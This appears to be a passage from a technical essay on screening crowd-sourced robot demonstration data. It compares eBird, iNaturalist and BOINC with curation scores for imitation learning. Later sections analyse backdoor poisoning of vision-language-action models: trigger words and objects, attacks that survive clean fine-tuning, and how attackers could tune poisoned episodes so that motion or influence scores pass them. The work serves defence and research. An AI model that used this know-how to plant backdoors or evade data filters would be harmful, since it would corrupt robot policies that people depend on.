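Most eBird records come without a photograph, so reviewers usually have only the birdwatcher's word. eBird's filter tests whether a report is plausible for its place and time. *eBird*, an early paper about the project, explains that for each month, regional editors set the highest count of each species that someone could report without a follow-up. Vermont's filter is a spreadsheet that reviewers maintain using past data and their own experience, according to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*. Anyone reporting a species the spreadsheet marks as rare has to add a supporting comment.

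The program warns birdwatchers immediately so they can correct typing errors. If they stand by the record, it goes to one of more than 950 regional experts. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015) report in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality* that the filter flags about 5% of records and that about half of those are marked invalid. The experts reviewed more than 3.5 million records in 2014, or about ten per expert per day.

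Those figures don't show how often the reviewers were right. Measuring that requires submitting records known to be false, as Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026) did in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*. In 2017 they created accounts for 196 invented birdwatchers and submitted lists of birds that nobody had seen. eBird accepted all 19,295 false records that fitted its expectations. It also accepted 27 (29%) of the 93 that fell just outside the expected place or season. The other 66 never entered the database, some because a reviewer rejected them and some because nobody acted on them in more than two and a half years. All the lists came from a few internet addresses, and no one seems to have noticed.

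The 29% is a rough figure because its standard error is about five percentage points and the university's review board barred the team from using another 102 records of the same kind. The result for ordinary-looking records is much more certain. Overall, the filter and the experts kept out 66 of 19,388 fakes, or about 0.3%.

Streby and colleagues go further and conclude that eBird's data mostly reflect eBird's own expectations. They treat the 71% rejection rate as a measure of how often eBird rejects true records that are slightly unusual. But every record used to calculate that rate was false, and a birdwatcher who had really seen the bird might have had a photograph or a better description. In a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore objects that the system worked as described, catching most of the fakes that triggered it, and that the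 team never compared eBird with other data. His objection to the broad conclusion is fair, but it doesn't account for the figure of 19,295.

Bird research may be able to tolerate false reports that look plausible. A false report of a common bird where it is common changes little, while a false report of a tropical bird in Vermont could mislead somebody, so the least plausible records also tend to do the most damage. The same is roughly true of ordinary noise in robot data, but not of backdoors, because an attacker can choose an episode that looks entirely normal and still links a trigger to the wrong action.

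Streby and colleagues cite work by Gorleri and Areta in which, in some circumstances, up to 71.4% of the photographs attached to expected records contradicted those records. eBird had accepted the records automatically, and nobody had looked at the photographs. Every robot episode comes with video, but the video helps only if a person or a program examines it.

### Plausibility filters for robot recordings

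In the Lego study's poisoned episodes, neither the observation nor the action ever changes, so a very simple filter would catch them. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and an episode has $T$ steps, a program can compute the share of steps at which nothing changes:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}[o_{t+1}=o_t]$$

For the poisoned episodes $F$ is 1. In an honest recording the arm has to move to reach the brick, so $F$ should be far lower, even with some dropped frames and pauses. A threshold of 0.9 would probably flag hardly any honest episodes. Checking whether the action ever changes would also work. So would comparing the action with the joint positions that follow it, because in the poisoned episodes the arm never moves toward the pose specified by the recorded action. On real hardware that would happen only if the arm were blocked or broken. Bühler and Schutera propose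 anomaly detection on training trajectories as future work.

Joint speed and timing are nearly as easy to check. At 30 frames a second, a change of $\Delta a$ between consecutive position commands implies a speed of $30\,\Delta a$, which the program can compare with the manufacturer's limit. It can also check that the time stamps are evenly spaced. These checks catch corrupted files, missing frames and sudden jumps, but they would pass the frozen Lego episodes, since a constant action has a speed of zero.

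Running these checks takes very little computing time, but setting the limits takes work, as it does for eBird's regional spreadsheets. A limit for one arm is wrong for another, and in Open X-Embodiment the same field holds positions in some datasets and velocities in others. An expert on each type of arm would have to maintain its limits.

A filter can also flag far more than errors. *No one-size-fits-all solution to clean GBIF* tested 13 automatic filters on records of 18 groups of animals, plants and fungi from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database. The filters flagged 44.3% of the records (25% to 90% depending on the group), but only 4.2% of all records were strictly erroneous. Most of the other flagged records were unsuitable for typical analyses, so they weren't simply false alarms. Still, a pool that applied the same limits to every robot could unintentionally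 lose most of the data from an unusual one.

The community data behind smolVLA contain 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours at 30 frames a second. If a filter flagged 5% of the episodes, the share of submissions that eBird's filter flags, experts would have only about five hours of video to watch.

A final-state check tests whether the task is done when the recording ends. For the Lego task, a program would look for the brick on the black square in the last overhead image. This is easy for one table with a fixed camera, but a pool with thousands of tasks needs either a separate check for each task or a general model that can compare an image with an instruction. Such models make mistakes. The table compares these checks on four kinds of poisoned episode. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks work, not measurements.

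| Poisoned episodes | Frozen image or constant action | Speed and timing | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm held in one pose (Bühler and Schutera) | Flagged | Pass | Flagged |
| Load dropped early (Zhang and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Flagged |
| Different task completed (Li and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Flagged if compared with the instruction |
| Mark added to correct driving (Kalra and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

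Checking the final state is by far the most useful of these. A program can apply it to every episode, and if maintainers delete everything that fails, they remove the poison in the middle two rows without needing to understand the trigger. They also delete honest failures, which some training methods could have used. The check has to be very accurate, because an attacker can compensate for deleted episodes by submitting more. If it detects 90% of failures, someone who submits 30 poisoned episodes will get about three through, which is as many as the Lego attack needed.

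Maintainers should keep rejected episodes outside the training set. Streby and colleagues complain that eBird permanently loses rejected records, so nobody can reconsider them when the filter changes. In a robot pool, an odd episode might show a good technique that no one had seen before, or provide evidence against a contributor who later comes under suspicion.

### Community agreement in iNaturalist

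iNaturalist takes a different approach because most of its records include a photograph. Other volunteers look at the picture and suggest a species. Under its rules, a record can become "research grade" once at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree. The photograph stays with the record, so an expert can re-examine it years later.

A comparison of iNaturalist and eBird gives some reason to trust both. Researchers at the University of California, Davis looked at 254 bird species in Northern California and Nevada in 2019 and 2022. The two platforms showed similar seasonal patterns for more than 97% of the species, according to The Wildlife Society. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that the data reliably captured known migration patterns. Because iNaturalist collects and checks its records differently, this agreement is evidence that the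 patterns in eBird's data are not largely a product of its filter. But a seasonal pattern summarizes many records, so a few dozen fakes would hardly change it.

Robot recordings suit this model better than bird lists do, because they come with video. Having two people watch every smolVLA episode would take about 196 hours of viewing in total at normal speed. Agreement between them would be good evidence about the outcome of an episode but weaker evidence about the uploader's honesty. On iNaturalist, the uploader's own identification counts as one of the two required, so one extra account can be enough to confirm a record that nobody else has looked at. A robot pool that copied this rule should at least exclude the uploader's vote and choose the viewers itself.

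Deliberate fraud sometimes also comes to light when someone asks for the original records. Streby and colleagues recall that leading medical journals retracted several papers on COVID-19 after it emerged that nobody could verify the source of the data, tens of thousands of patient records that a third party had compiled. The data had looked plausible enough to pass review, and the failure to verify their source did not prove that someone had made them up. When an episode seems suspicious, a pool's operators could likewise ask the contributor for the uncut camera files or a short new recording at the same table.

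### Repeating the work in volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people let a research project use their computers' idle time. Many projects have used the BOINC platform, including SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Volunteers' machines may be faulty, and some volunteers cheat, perhaps to rise in a published ranking.

BOINC's basic safeguard is replication, which means sending the same job to several machines and comparing the results. Suppose each result is wrong with probability $\varphi$, independently of the others, and that in the worst case all wrong results match. With three copies and a majority vote, the remaining error is

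$$3\varphi^2(1-\varphi)+\varphi^3$$

Sending each job to three machines and accepting the result that at least two of them return reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%, but takes three times as much computing. It offers no protection if one person controls two of the three machines.

To save computing time, BOINC can use adaptive replication, which does not repeat jobs sent to highly reliable machines. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule as intolerant of cheaters, because a bad result immediately lowers a machine's reputation. An attacker can still avoid the repeats by first doing plenty of honest work. Similarly, models that estimate demonstrators' expertise would rate an attacker with 100 good episodes as reliable.

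Luis Sarmenta proposed a cheaper method in the early 2000s. The server occasionally hands out a job whose answer it already knows. If a machine gets one wrong, the server bans it and throws away everything it has ever returned. The remaining error takes only a few steps to derive. Let $f$ be the share of saboteurs, $s$ the share of jobs on which they cheat, $q$ the share of jobs that are spot checks, and $n$ the number of jobs each machine has done. A saboteur gets caught on any given job with probability $qs$ and therefore survives all $n$ with probability $(1-qs)^n$. Among the results that the server keeps, the share of wrong ones is

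$$\varepsilon=\frac{s f(1-qs)^n}{(1-f)+f(1-qs)^n}$$

Take one saboteur in ten, spot checks on 10% of jobs and 100 jobs per machine. If saboteurs always cheat, almost none survive, and the error is about 0.0003%. If they cheat on 10% of jobs, it is 0.39%, which is close to the worst they can do. For long runs, the maximum is approximately

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,q\,n}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The error therefore shrinks as machines do more work, without any replication at all.

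Spot-checking works better for scientific computing than it would for a robot pool. A saboteur who cheats on 3% of jobs has a 74% chance of surviving, and the remaining error rate is 0.23%. In a pool of 22,900 episodes, that would be about 50 poisoned ones. Errors at that rate may not matter in a calculation that averages over millions of results, but a backdoor might need far fewer than 50 episodes. Spot-checking robot data, by having a reviewer watch a random tenth of each contributor's episodes, is also weaker because reviewers overlook some poison. If they recognize half of it, $q$ falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the saboteur's chance of surviving rises to 86%.

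Christoforou and colleagues add payments and penalties. In their model, altruistic workers always return the right result, malicious workers always return a wrong one, and rational workers do whatever benefits them most. The server sometimes computes a job itself to check the answers, rewards or punishes the workers, and keeps a reputation score for each. Under certain conditions, the system provably reaches a state in which the server always obtains the right result.

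Getting answers right from the thousandth job onward is a good result for a server, but a pool's early episodes stay in the training data unless someone removes them. A contributor who plants a backdoor also fits none of the three types, because most of that person's work is good. Payments might help with rational contributors who rush through episodes to earn a reward, by giving them a reason to slow down.

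### Repeating a demonstration

Replication works for BOINC because each of its jobs has one correct answer. A demonstration has no single correct answer, but parts of it can still be repeated.

The easiest way to repeat a demonstration is to replay the recorded joint positions in a simulator that contains only the arm. This can reveal motions that the arm could not make or that would make it collide with itself. Mirchandani and colleagues ran such a simulation live during their café experiment, updating it at every step to warn users of collisions between the arms. The simulator would also need the brick's position, weight and friction to show whether the replayed actions would put the brick on the square. Community recordings rarely contain these, so someone would have to reconstruct the scene from the video.

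A second laboratory could instead replay the actions on a real arm of the same type, or have its own operator do the task. If each repeat takes one minute, including resetting the table, repeating all 22,900 smolVLA episodes would take about 380 hours of robot time. Repeating a random 10% would take 38 hours, which a laboratory could manage in a week if it had the right arms and could copy the scenes. Perhaps no other laboratory could repeat recordings from a particular surgical robot.

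Neither kind of repetition is likely to expose a trigger by accident. If the operator in the second laboratory types "Place the blue Lego on the black square" and leaves out the strange word, the robot places the Lego normally. Replaying an episode in which the robot smoothly performs the attacker's task reproduces the same motion, so the two runs match. They would differ only if the original episode failed at its stated task, and checking its final state would have shown that for much less money.

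Repetition could still help in a way that has no parallel in volunteer computing. Suppose the second laboratory copies the instruction and scene exactly, including an odd word or a seemingly irrelevant coffee mug, and adds its own honest demonstrations to the pool. The attacker's demonstrations are then no longer the only ones that contain the trigger. With two honest repeats for each poisoned episode, a policy that reproduces the distribution of its data should follow the attacker about a third of the time instead of nearly always. This estimate is based on the training objective, and the actual effect could be larger or smaller. Repeating every episode in a pool would take a lot of work, but repeating a few suspicious ones may be reasonable.

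### What the café's crowd contributed

RoboCrowd, the café experiment, is the closest that robotics has come to citizen science with real robot arms. Its 231 users signed in by tapping a university ID card. This makes it much harder for one person to pose as 196 people, as happened at eBird, but it excludes anyone without a card.

Although users had instructions and candy as a reward, they spent only 54.2% of their time in the 817 episodes on the requested tasks. They spent 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% on free play, such as trying to unwrap the candy with the grippers. The team marked free play as 0 and graded the rest by hand. The top grade for a task, 3, required smooth motion and no more than two retries at any step. A grade of 1 meant more than four retries, a disturbed scene, or a method very different from the expert's, such as using the other arm. Grading down different methods is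 convenient for training one consistent policy, but it penalizes people who succeed in another way.

The graders labeled each moment separately, so a trainer could keep the first half of an episode and discard the rest if the user had started playing with the candy. Automatic filters for speed or frozen images would not have removed this play, because the users were still moving the arms in physically possible ways.

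Mirchandani and colleagues then trained some policies on expert demonstrations alone, some on a simple mixture of expert and crowd demonstrations for the task, and some on the mixture followed by further training on the expert demonstrations alone. They ran each policy 40 times. The first four rows give success rates in percent. No policy completed either of the last two tasks, so those rows give the percentage of steps achieved.

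| Task | Expert demonstrations | Experts only | Mixture | Mixture, then experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 30 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 30 | 42.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Pick up a Hershey Kiss | 60 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, second scene | 80 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Fill a cup with jelly beans | 100 | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take a Hi-Chew from a closed bag | 100 | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

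Simple mixing did worse than expert data alone on four of the six tasks. Finishing with expert data did better than expert data alone on four, and it used fewer training steps in total (150,000 instead of 200,000). With 40 trials, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about eight points, so the small differences on the first two tasks could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 20% to 40% is more convincing. The jelly bean task is a clear exception, which the team attributes to unusually varied crowd data.

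Crowd data also helped with a task that the crowd had never done. A policy trained on people's attempts to open the bag of candy, and then on 50 expert demonstrations, slid open a bag of tools in 80% of trials, compared with 60% without the crowd's data. For ordinary noise, it is therefore sensible to train on everyone's data first and then on demonstrations from trusted people.

### Whether trusted data remove a backdoor

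The same recipe might weaken a backdoor, since the trusted demonstrations come last. The Lego study added the poisoned episodes in the final stage, so it did not test whether later clean training would remove the trigger.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They planted backdoors in OpenVLA while training it on one collection of simulated tasks, then trained it further on clean demonstrations of other tasks. This is closer to downloading a policy and adapting it than earlier tests that kept the original tasks. Their attack success rate measures how much the trigger reduces task success compared with a clean model, with a deduction if the policy also gets worse without the trigger.

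After the clean training, a basic data-poisoning attack that pasted a fixed mark into the images had a success rate of 7.8%. The rate was 31.7% for *BadVLA*, whose attacker controls the earlier training, and 95.3% for Zhou and colleagues' own attack, in which the attacker prepares the base model so that the attack survives such training. On a real arm, the last two attacks had success rates of 36.6% and 79.8%, but these figures are less certain because the clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks.

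The 7.8% may understate the risk to a pool, even though contributors cannot prepare a base model. In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues re-recorded demonstrations with an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger, and trained the whole model on clean and poisoned data together without any special protection for the backdoor. After the clean training, the attack success rate was still 42.2%. The robot completed its task in about 92% of trials without the trigger and 53% with it. The 42.2% may be too high for a pool, because these attackers could decide how heavily to weight the poisoned demonstrations and a contributor can't. But the demonstrations were physically plausible throughout, so they would have passed a check for frozen images or impossible speeds.

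More clean training may not remove a backdoor either. Over 5,000 steps of clean training, the success rate of Huang and colleagues' backdoor fell by 13 percentage points, nine of them in the first 1,000 steps. The robot's success at its proper task also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the backdoor may have weakened partly because the robot got worse at everything. Because the attacker controlled the original training, this backdoor was probably harder to remove than one planted through data alone.

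Trusted fine-tuning is still worth doing, since it helps with noise and a laboratory often has to record demonstrations of its own task anyway. What those demonstrations contain may matter as much as how many there are. Recordings of a bare table with one fixed instruction contain nothing that would change how the policy responds to a mug or the word "carefully". Demonstrations with everyday clutter and varied wording would provide examples of correct behavior for at least the triggers that happen to appear in them, although neither Zhou and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this.

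## Scoring individual demonstrations for quality

Many roboticists give each demonstration a curation score, a number meant to reflect its quality, and train only on the ones with high scores. Unlike an expertise estimate, which rates a whole contributor, a curation score could in principle pick out three bad episodes among a hundred good ones from the same account. It also doesn't require a record of who operated the robot.

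Some scores use only the recorded motion. Others require a trained policy, and often trials on a robot as well.

### Scores from the motion

A hesitant operator makes many small corrections, so one way to score a demonstration is to measure its smoothness. The simplest measure is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, averaged over the episode. Another measure, spectral arc length, comes from rehabilitation research, which used it to assess patients' arm movements. To compute it, a program breaks the gripper's speed over time into frequencies and measures how long and jagged the resulting spectrum is. A series of small adjustments gives a longer spectrum than one deliberate reach.

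Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, proposed a score that takes about ten seconds to compute for a dataset of 300 demonstrations. If $P_i(k)$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the gripper's recorded positions, the score is the total power:

$$W_i=\sum_k \lVert P_i(k)\rVert^2$$

Sojib and colleagues discard the demonstrations with the highest total power because they expect shaky demonstrations to have more of it. In one test, five older adults at a retirement facility each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a robot arm. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, separately on each person's data. Removing the worst-scoring 40% of the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, and the rate rose for all five people.

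Other scores measure how unusual a demonstration is rather than how rough it is. An isolation forest uses summary numbers for each demonstration, such as the average and spread of its actions, and repeatedly splits the dataset at random values of those numbers. An outlier is isolated after only a few splits. A nearest-neighbor score is the distance from a demonstration to the most similar ones in the dataset. Both methods rely on good demonstrations resembling each other, which is plausible for one task at one table but much less so for a pooled dataset.

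### Scores from a policy

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied this to demonstrations. They train a policy on all the data, run it repeatedly, and set $R_j$ to 1 if trial $j$ succeeded and −1 if it failed. Write $g(x,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make action $a$ more likely. For a policy trained by maximizing the log-likelihood, the score of demonstration $i$ is, up to a constant factor,

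$$I_i=\sum_j R_j\sum_{(x',a')\,\in\,\text{trial } j}\;\;\sum_{(x,a)\,\in\,\text{demonstration } i} g(x',a')^{\top}H^{-1}g(x,a)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A demonstration scores high if training on it makes the actions from successful trials more likely, and low if it does the same for failed ones. On robomimic, Agia and colleagues report state-of-the-art policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen this way.

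QoQ, which Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality over Quantity*, replaces the trials with a small set $\mathcal V$ of trusted demonstrations. It leaves out $H$ and scales every gradient to length 1, written $\hat g$. Each recorded step then gets the score

$$\max_{(x',a')\,\in\,\mathcal V}\;\hat g(x',a')^{\top}\hat g(x,a)$$

and the demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Taking the maximum means that each step is compared with the most relevant trusted step, so a good reaching motion doesn't lose points for being unlike a grasp. Lee and colleagues recorded 100 attempts to grasp a banana with a real arm, 40 of which failed. A VLA fine-tuned on the 60 best-scoring attempts succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. The trusted demonstrations have to come from the same kind of robot, so a pool would need a separate set for each.

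Demo-SCORE judges demonstrations using trial runs of a trained policy instead of gradients. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several points during training. They then train a small classifier to predict from the robot's joint positions whether a trial will succeed, check it on trials from a later point, and drop the demonstrations with a low average prediction. All the demonstrations in their main tests had succeeded, but the robot couldn't copy some of them reliably. For example, it often failed when it reached for a strawberry from above, and the method mostly removed demonstrations that used this approach. Across four tasks on a real robot, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average.

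Chen and colleagues also tried Demo-SCORE on the café's recordings of the jelly bean task, where crowd data had hurt most. Filtering a mixture of 124 crowd and 100 expert demonstrations raised the share of steps completed from 27% to 49%, but the café team's policy had reached 48.9% with expert demonstrations alone. If the two set-ups are comparable, filtering removed the harm from the crowd data without gaining any benefit from it.

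In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) remove parts of episodes instead of whole ones. They train a network to estimate from two camera images how much time normally separates them. If a two-second stretch contains only half a second's worth of progress, the difference of 1.5 seconds counts against it. A second component removes stretches whose images and actions nearly duplicate those of other stretches. Filtering raised success rates over training on all the data by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic, 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment data and 32.9 on a real robot. The progress estimate mostly flagged slow motion, failed grasps and pauses. It would also penalize stirring a pot, because Zhang and colleagues assume that progress is steady.

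Computing policy-based scores for a whole pool would take a lot of robot time. On the real robot, Chen and colleagues used 100 to 125 trials per task. At one minute per trial, running 100 trials for each of the 1,222 datasets in the *MolmoAct2* selection would take about 2,000 hours, even if each dataset contained only one task.

### Detecting a defect and improving the policy

The developers of these scores mostly tested them on different data in different ways. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared seven scores on one simulated task, in which an arm carries an object to a goal. In each test, 40% of the demonstrations were defective. The defects were either subtle, such as shaking, tremor or truncation, or a structural error in which the gripper opened too early and dropped the object.

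Bedi measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. For each score, he also trained policies on 150 demonstrations that it rated highly and measured how often the policies succeeded. The table shows five of the scores and two reference conditions.

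| Filter | AUROC, subtle defects | Policy success | AUROC, early release | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.3% | | 36.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Similarity to the average path | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Episode length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
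| True labels | | 72.0% | | 62.7% |

The isolation forest detected subtle defects almost perfectly, and removing the demonstrations it flagged brought the policy's performance close to the level reached with the true labels. It was little better than guessing at detecting early release. The smoothness score tended to rank demonstrations with a dropped object above good ones.

The nearest-neighbor score detected early release well, but filtering with it recovered only 12 of the 27 percentage points lost to the defect. Bedi describes this as a third, but his figures give about 45%. Similarity to the average path also detected the defect fairly well, but filtering with it recovered almost nothing. A filter also discards some good demonstrations, and AUROC doesn't measure whether the policy needed them.

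Some of these contrasts follow from the design of the test, as Bedi acknowledges. He chose one kind of defect that appears in the actions and another that appears mainly in the arm's path. The isolation forest used only the actions, while the nearest-neighbor score also used the path, so the comparison doesn't show that nearest neighbors are the better algorithm. The policy figures come from only three training runs each and are less certain than the detection figures. For example, smoothness raised success to 70.0% on subtle defects even though it detected them no better than guessing.

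### Scores that mostly measure length

In a second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) used LIBERO and again had the gripper open too early. Five scores reached an AUROC of 1.00 because the defective episodes were longer. They ran to the 500-step limit, while the good ones ended when the task was done, after about 325 steps. When Bedi cut every episode to 324 steps, the AUROC fell to 0.44 for the isolation forest and 0.71 for the nearest-neighbor score. In a dataset like the Lego one, where every episode lasts 15 seconds, length would not have revealed the defective episodes.

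This audit's policy results should be read with caution. The dataset had 80 demonstrations, only 16 of them good, and each filter kept 60. Even a perfect filter would therefore have kept 44 defective demonstrations, or 73% of the filtered set. A policy trained on all 80, of which 80% were defective, succeeded in 3.3% of trials, yet two of the filters led to success rates of 90.0% and 91.1%. Perhaps the policy is extremely sensitive to the mixture, or the remaining defective episodes happened to be less harmful. The results don't include a count of the good demonstrations in each filtered set, which would help to explain the difference. Bedi also fitted several of the scores to demonstrations already known to be good, and a pooled dataset may not have any.

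The result for length is much firmer, and two later audits found the same problem in human demonstrations. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested spectral arc length on robomimic recordings by operators whom the benchmark's creators had rated. Spectral arc length separated the better operators from the worse ones with an AUROC of 0.952, but episode length alone reached 0.957. The worse operators averaged 304 steps, compared with 143 for the better ones. Among 40 episodes of similar length, the AUROC for spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while that for plain jerk rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 episodes came from the worse operators, so the exact values are uncertain, but the same reversal appeared on a second task.

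Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that the spectral-power score has a similar problem for a mathematical reason. By Parseval's theorem, the total power across all frequencies equals a sum over the original positions. If $p_i(t)$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ and the episode has $T_i$ steps, then

$$W_i=T_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\lVert p_i(t)\rVert^2=T_i^2\cdot\text{mean of }\lVert p_i(t)\rVert^2$$

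The score doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling the steps of a smooth demonstration into jerky motion would leave it unchanged. Within a task, the mean squared position varied by only about 4%, so the score was nearly proportional to the square of the demonstration's length. On robomimic's nut-placing task, ranking by spectral power and ranking by length selected the same 150 of 300 demonstrations.

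The formula measures position from the origin of the coordinate system, so the same motion twice as far from the origin gets four times the score. Open X-Embodiment pools demonstrations without aligning their coordinate frames, so a single ranking of them would partly depend on where each laboratory put its origin.

The improvement for the older adults could still be real, since novices who struggle take longer, and dropping their longest attempts may well help. But a maintainer could get nearly the same ranking by counting frames, and an attacker can easily fake length by trimming the episode.

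### Scoring by phase

An early release happens during the lift, so averaging a score over the whole episode might hide it. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, divided each demonstration into approach, descent, lift and transport. He picked the score that worked best in each phase, ranked the demonstrations phase by phase, and averaged the ranks. He compared this with two simpler methods, using the same score in every phase and using a single score over the whole episode. On three LIBERO tasks, choosing a score for each phase never did better than both. On one task, it achieved 22.7% success, compared with 48.0% for the same score in every phase and 30.7% for the whole-episode score.

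Bedi's explanation is that three phases without a defect dilute the evidence from the fourth. A rough calculation supports this. If 16 of 80 demonstrations are good, the lift ranking separates them perfectly, and the other three rankings are random, the AUROC falls from 1.0 for the lift alone to about 0.75 for the averaged ranking.

He also reused the design that keeps 60 of 80 demonstrations, and results varied widely between training runs. On another task, phase scoring led to 100% success in three runs, 90% in one and 0% in one. In his table, every phase has the same best score on two of the three tasks, which contradicts his claim that no phase had the same best score on any two. The dilution argument doesn't depend on these results, and it also applies to any score that averages over 450 steps when an attacker has altered only 20.

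### Filtering compared with keeping everything

Xu and colleagues compared filtered subsets with random subsets of the same size and with the full dataset. They used demonstrations from operators of mixed skill, all of whom had completed the task. The results below are for a diffusion policy on the nut-placing task, where training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7% success.

| Selection | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
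|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest episodes | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| CUPID, reimplemented | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most varied paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Several filters beat random selection, but none was significantly better than keeping every demonstration. CUPID took about 36 hours on a GPU and did about as well as sorting demonstrations by length. When Xu and colleagues computed CUPID's scores from three separately trained policies, the rankings agreed only weakly (correlations of 0.16 to 0.31). They used their own implementation on small datasets without camera images, so this doesn't refute the original results. Sojib and colleagues reported average success of 53% with CUPID and 58% with unfiltered data, though they were testing CUPID against their own method.

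Small changes in measurement can make filtering appear to help. Xu and colleagues first tested policies from several points in each training run, with 50 trials per point, and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final policy, with 200 trials, success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered data.

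Filtering helps much more when the data contain failures. Bassi used 3,900 machine-generated episodes, of which only 18% succeeded. A policy trained on a random half of them succeeded 36.0% of the time, while one trained only on the 716 successes reached 89.2%. Filtering by any of the four motion scores did far worse. Keeping the half with the best trajectory-envelope distance, which measures how far a motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself, gave 24.0% success, lower than the random half. The successful episodes contained large, decisive movements, while in many failures the arm hovered near the can and barely moved, which counts as smooth.

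Whether a score helps can also depend on the policy. Filtering by jerk made no clear difference to the behavior-cloning policy in that test, but it raised the success rate of a diffusion policy from 11.6% to 21.2%. For ordinary noise, then, checking whether the brick is on the square would probably improve a pool more than measuring how smoothly it got there. A laboratory adapting a policy to one task could still consider scores that use the robot's own trials, because running the trials is practical in that setting.

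### What happens to a poisoned episode

A search found no published test of a curation score on episodes with a trigger. Sojib and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial demonstrations. The closest experiment is in *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which added faulty demonstrations to six small control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum, and used influence functions to trace them. With 5% faulty data, its method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the pendulum, compared with 0.72 for a standard influence function. On a simulated lunar lander with 10% faulty data, it reached only 0.67. *IF-CPS* calls the faulty data "poisoning", but appears to use the term for bad demonstrations in general, without a trigger.

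We therefore have to infer from the scores' formulas how they would rate published attacks. Any person watching the Lego study's three poisoned episodes would reject them, because the recorded arm never moves. But their jerk is zero, so they would rank as the smoothest demonstrations in the dataset. Their length is normal, so their spectral power would be roughly normal too. A nearest-neighbor score might also pass them because they closely resemble one another. An isolation forest would probably flag them because their actions never vary, and SCIZOR should remove nearly all of their steps, both for lack of progress and as duplicates.

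Less obvious poison would be harder to catch. Kalra and colleagues' red square changes only the image, so it does not affect any score computed from the motion. Huang and colleagues kept only poisoned episodes in which the simulated robot completed the attacker's task, replayed the actions to confirm this, and removed idle steps. A smoothness or success check would detect little wrong with such episodes unless it compared the outcome with the instruction. Attackers can also easily compute motion scores themselves, so they can record several versions of an episode and submit the one that scores best.

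Policy-based scores can miss backdoors, as can defenses that remove the most influential contributors. These scores measure a demonstration's effect on trials or trusted demonstrations that normally don't contain the trigger, and a well-designed backdoor has very little effect without it.

CUPID's formula gives another reason to expect this. Suppose the policy chooses among 256 bins for an action and has learned to give the planted action $a^\dagger$ probability 0.99 when the trigger is present. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a^\dagger\mid\tau(x))$ with respect to the network's 256 outputs then has a length of at most 0.014, compared with about 1 for an action the policy considers very unlikely. The demonstration's influence shrinks along with this gradient, unless $H^{-1}$ magnifies it. Demonstrations that plant a thoroughly learned backdoor would thus tend to score close to zero, somewhere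 in the middle of the ranking.

An honest operator might approach the brick from the left when nearly everyone else approaches from the right. The policy has few such examples and has learned them poorly, so the gradients from this demonstration are large. If they also push the policy away from the actions taken in successful trials, the demonstration gets a strongly negative score. CUPID would then discard this rare but useful demonstration before a poisoned one.

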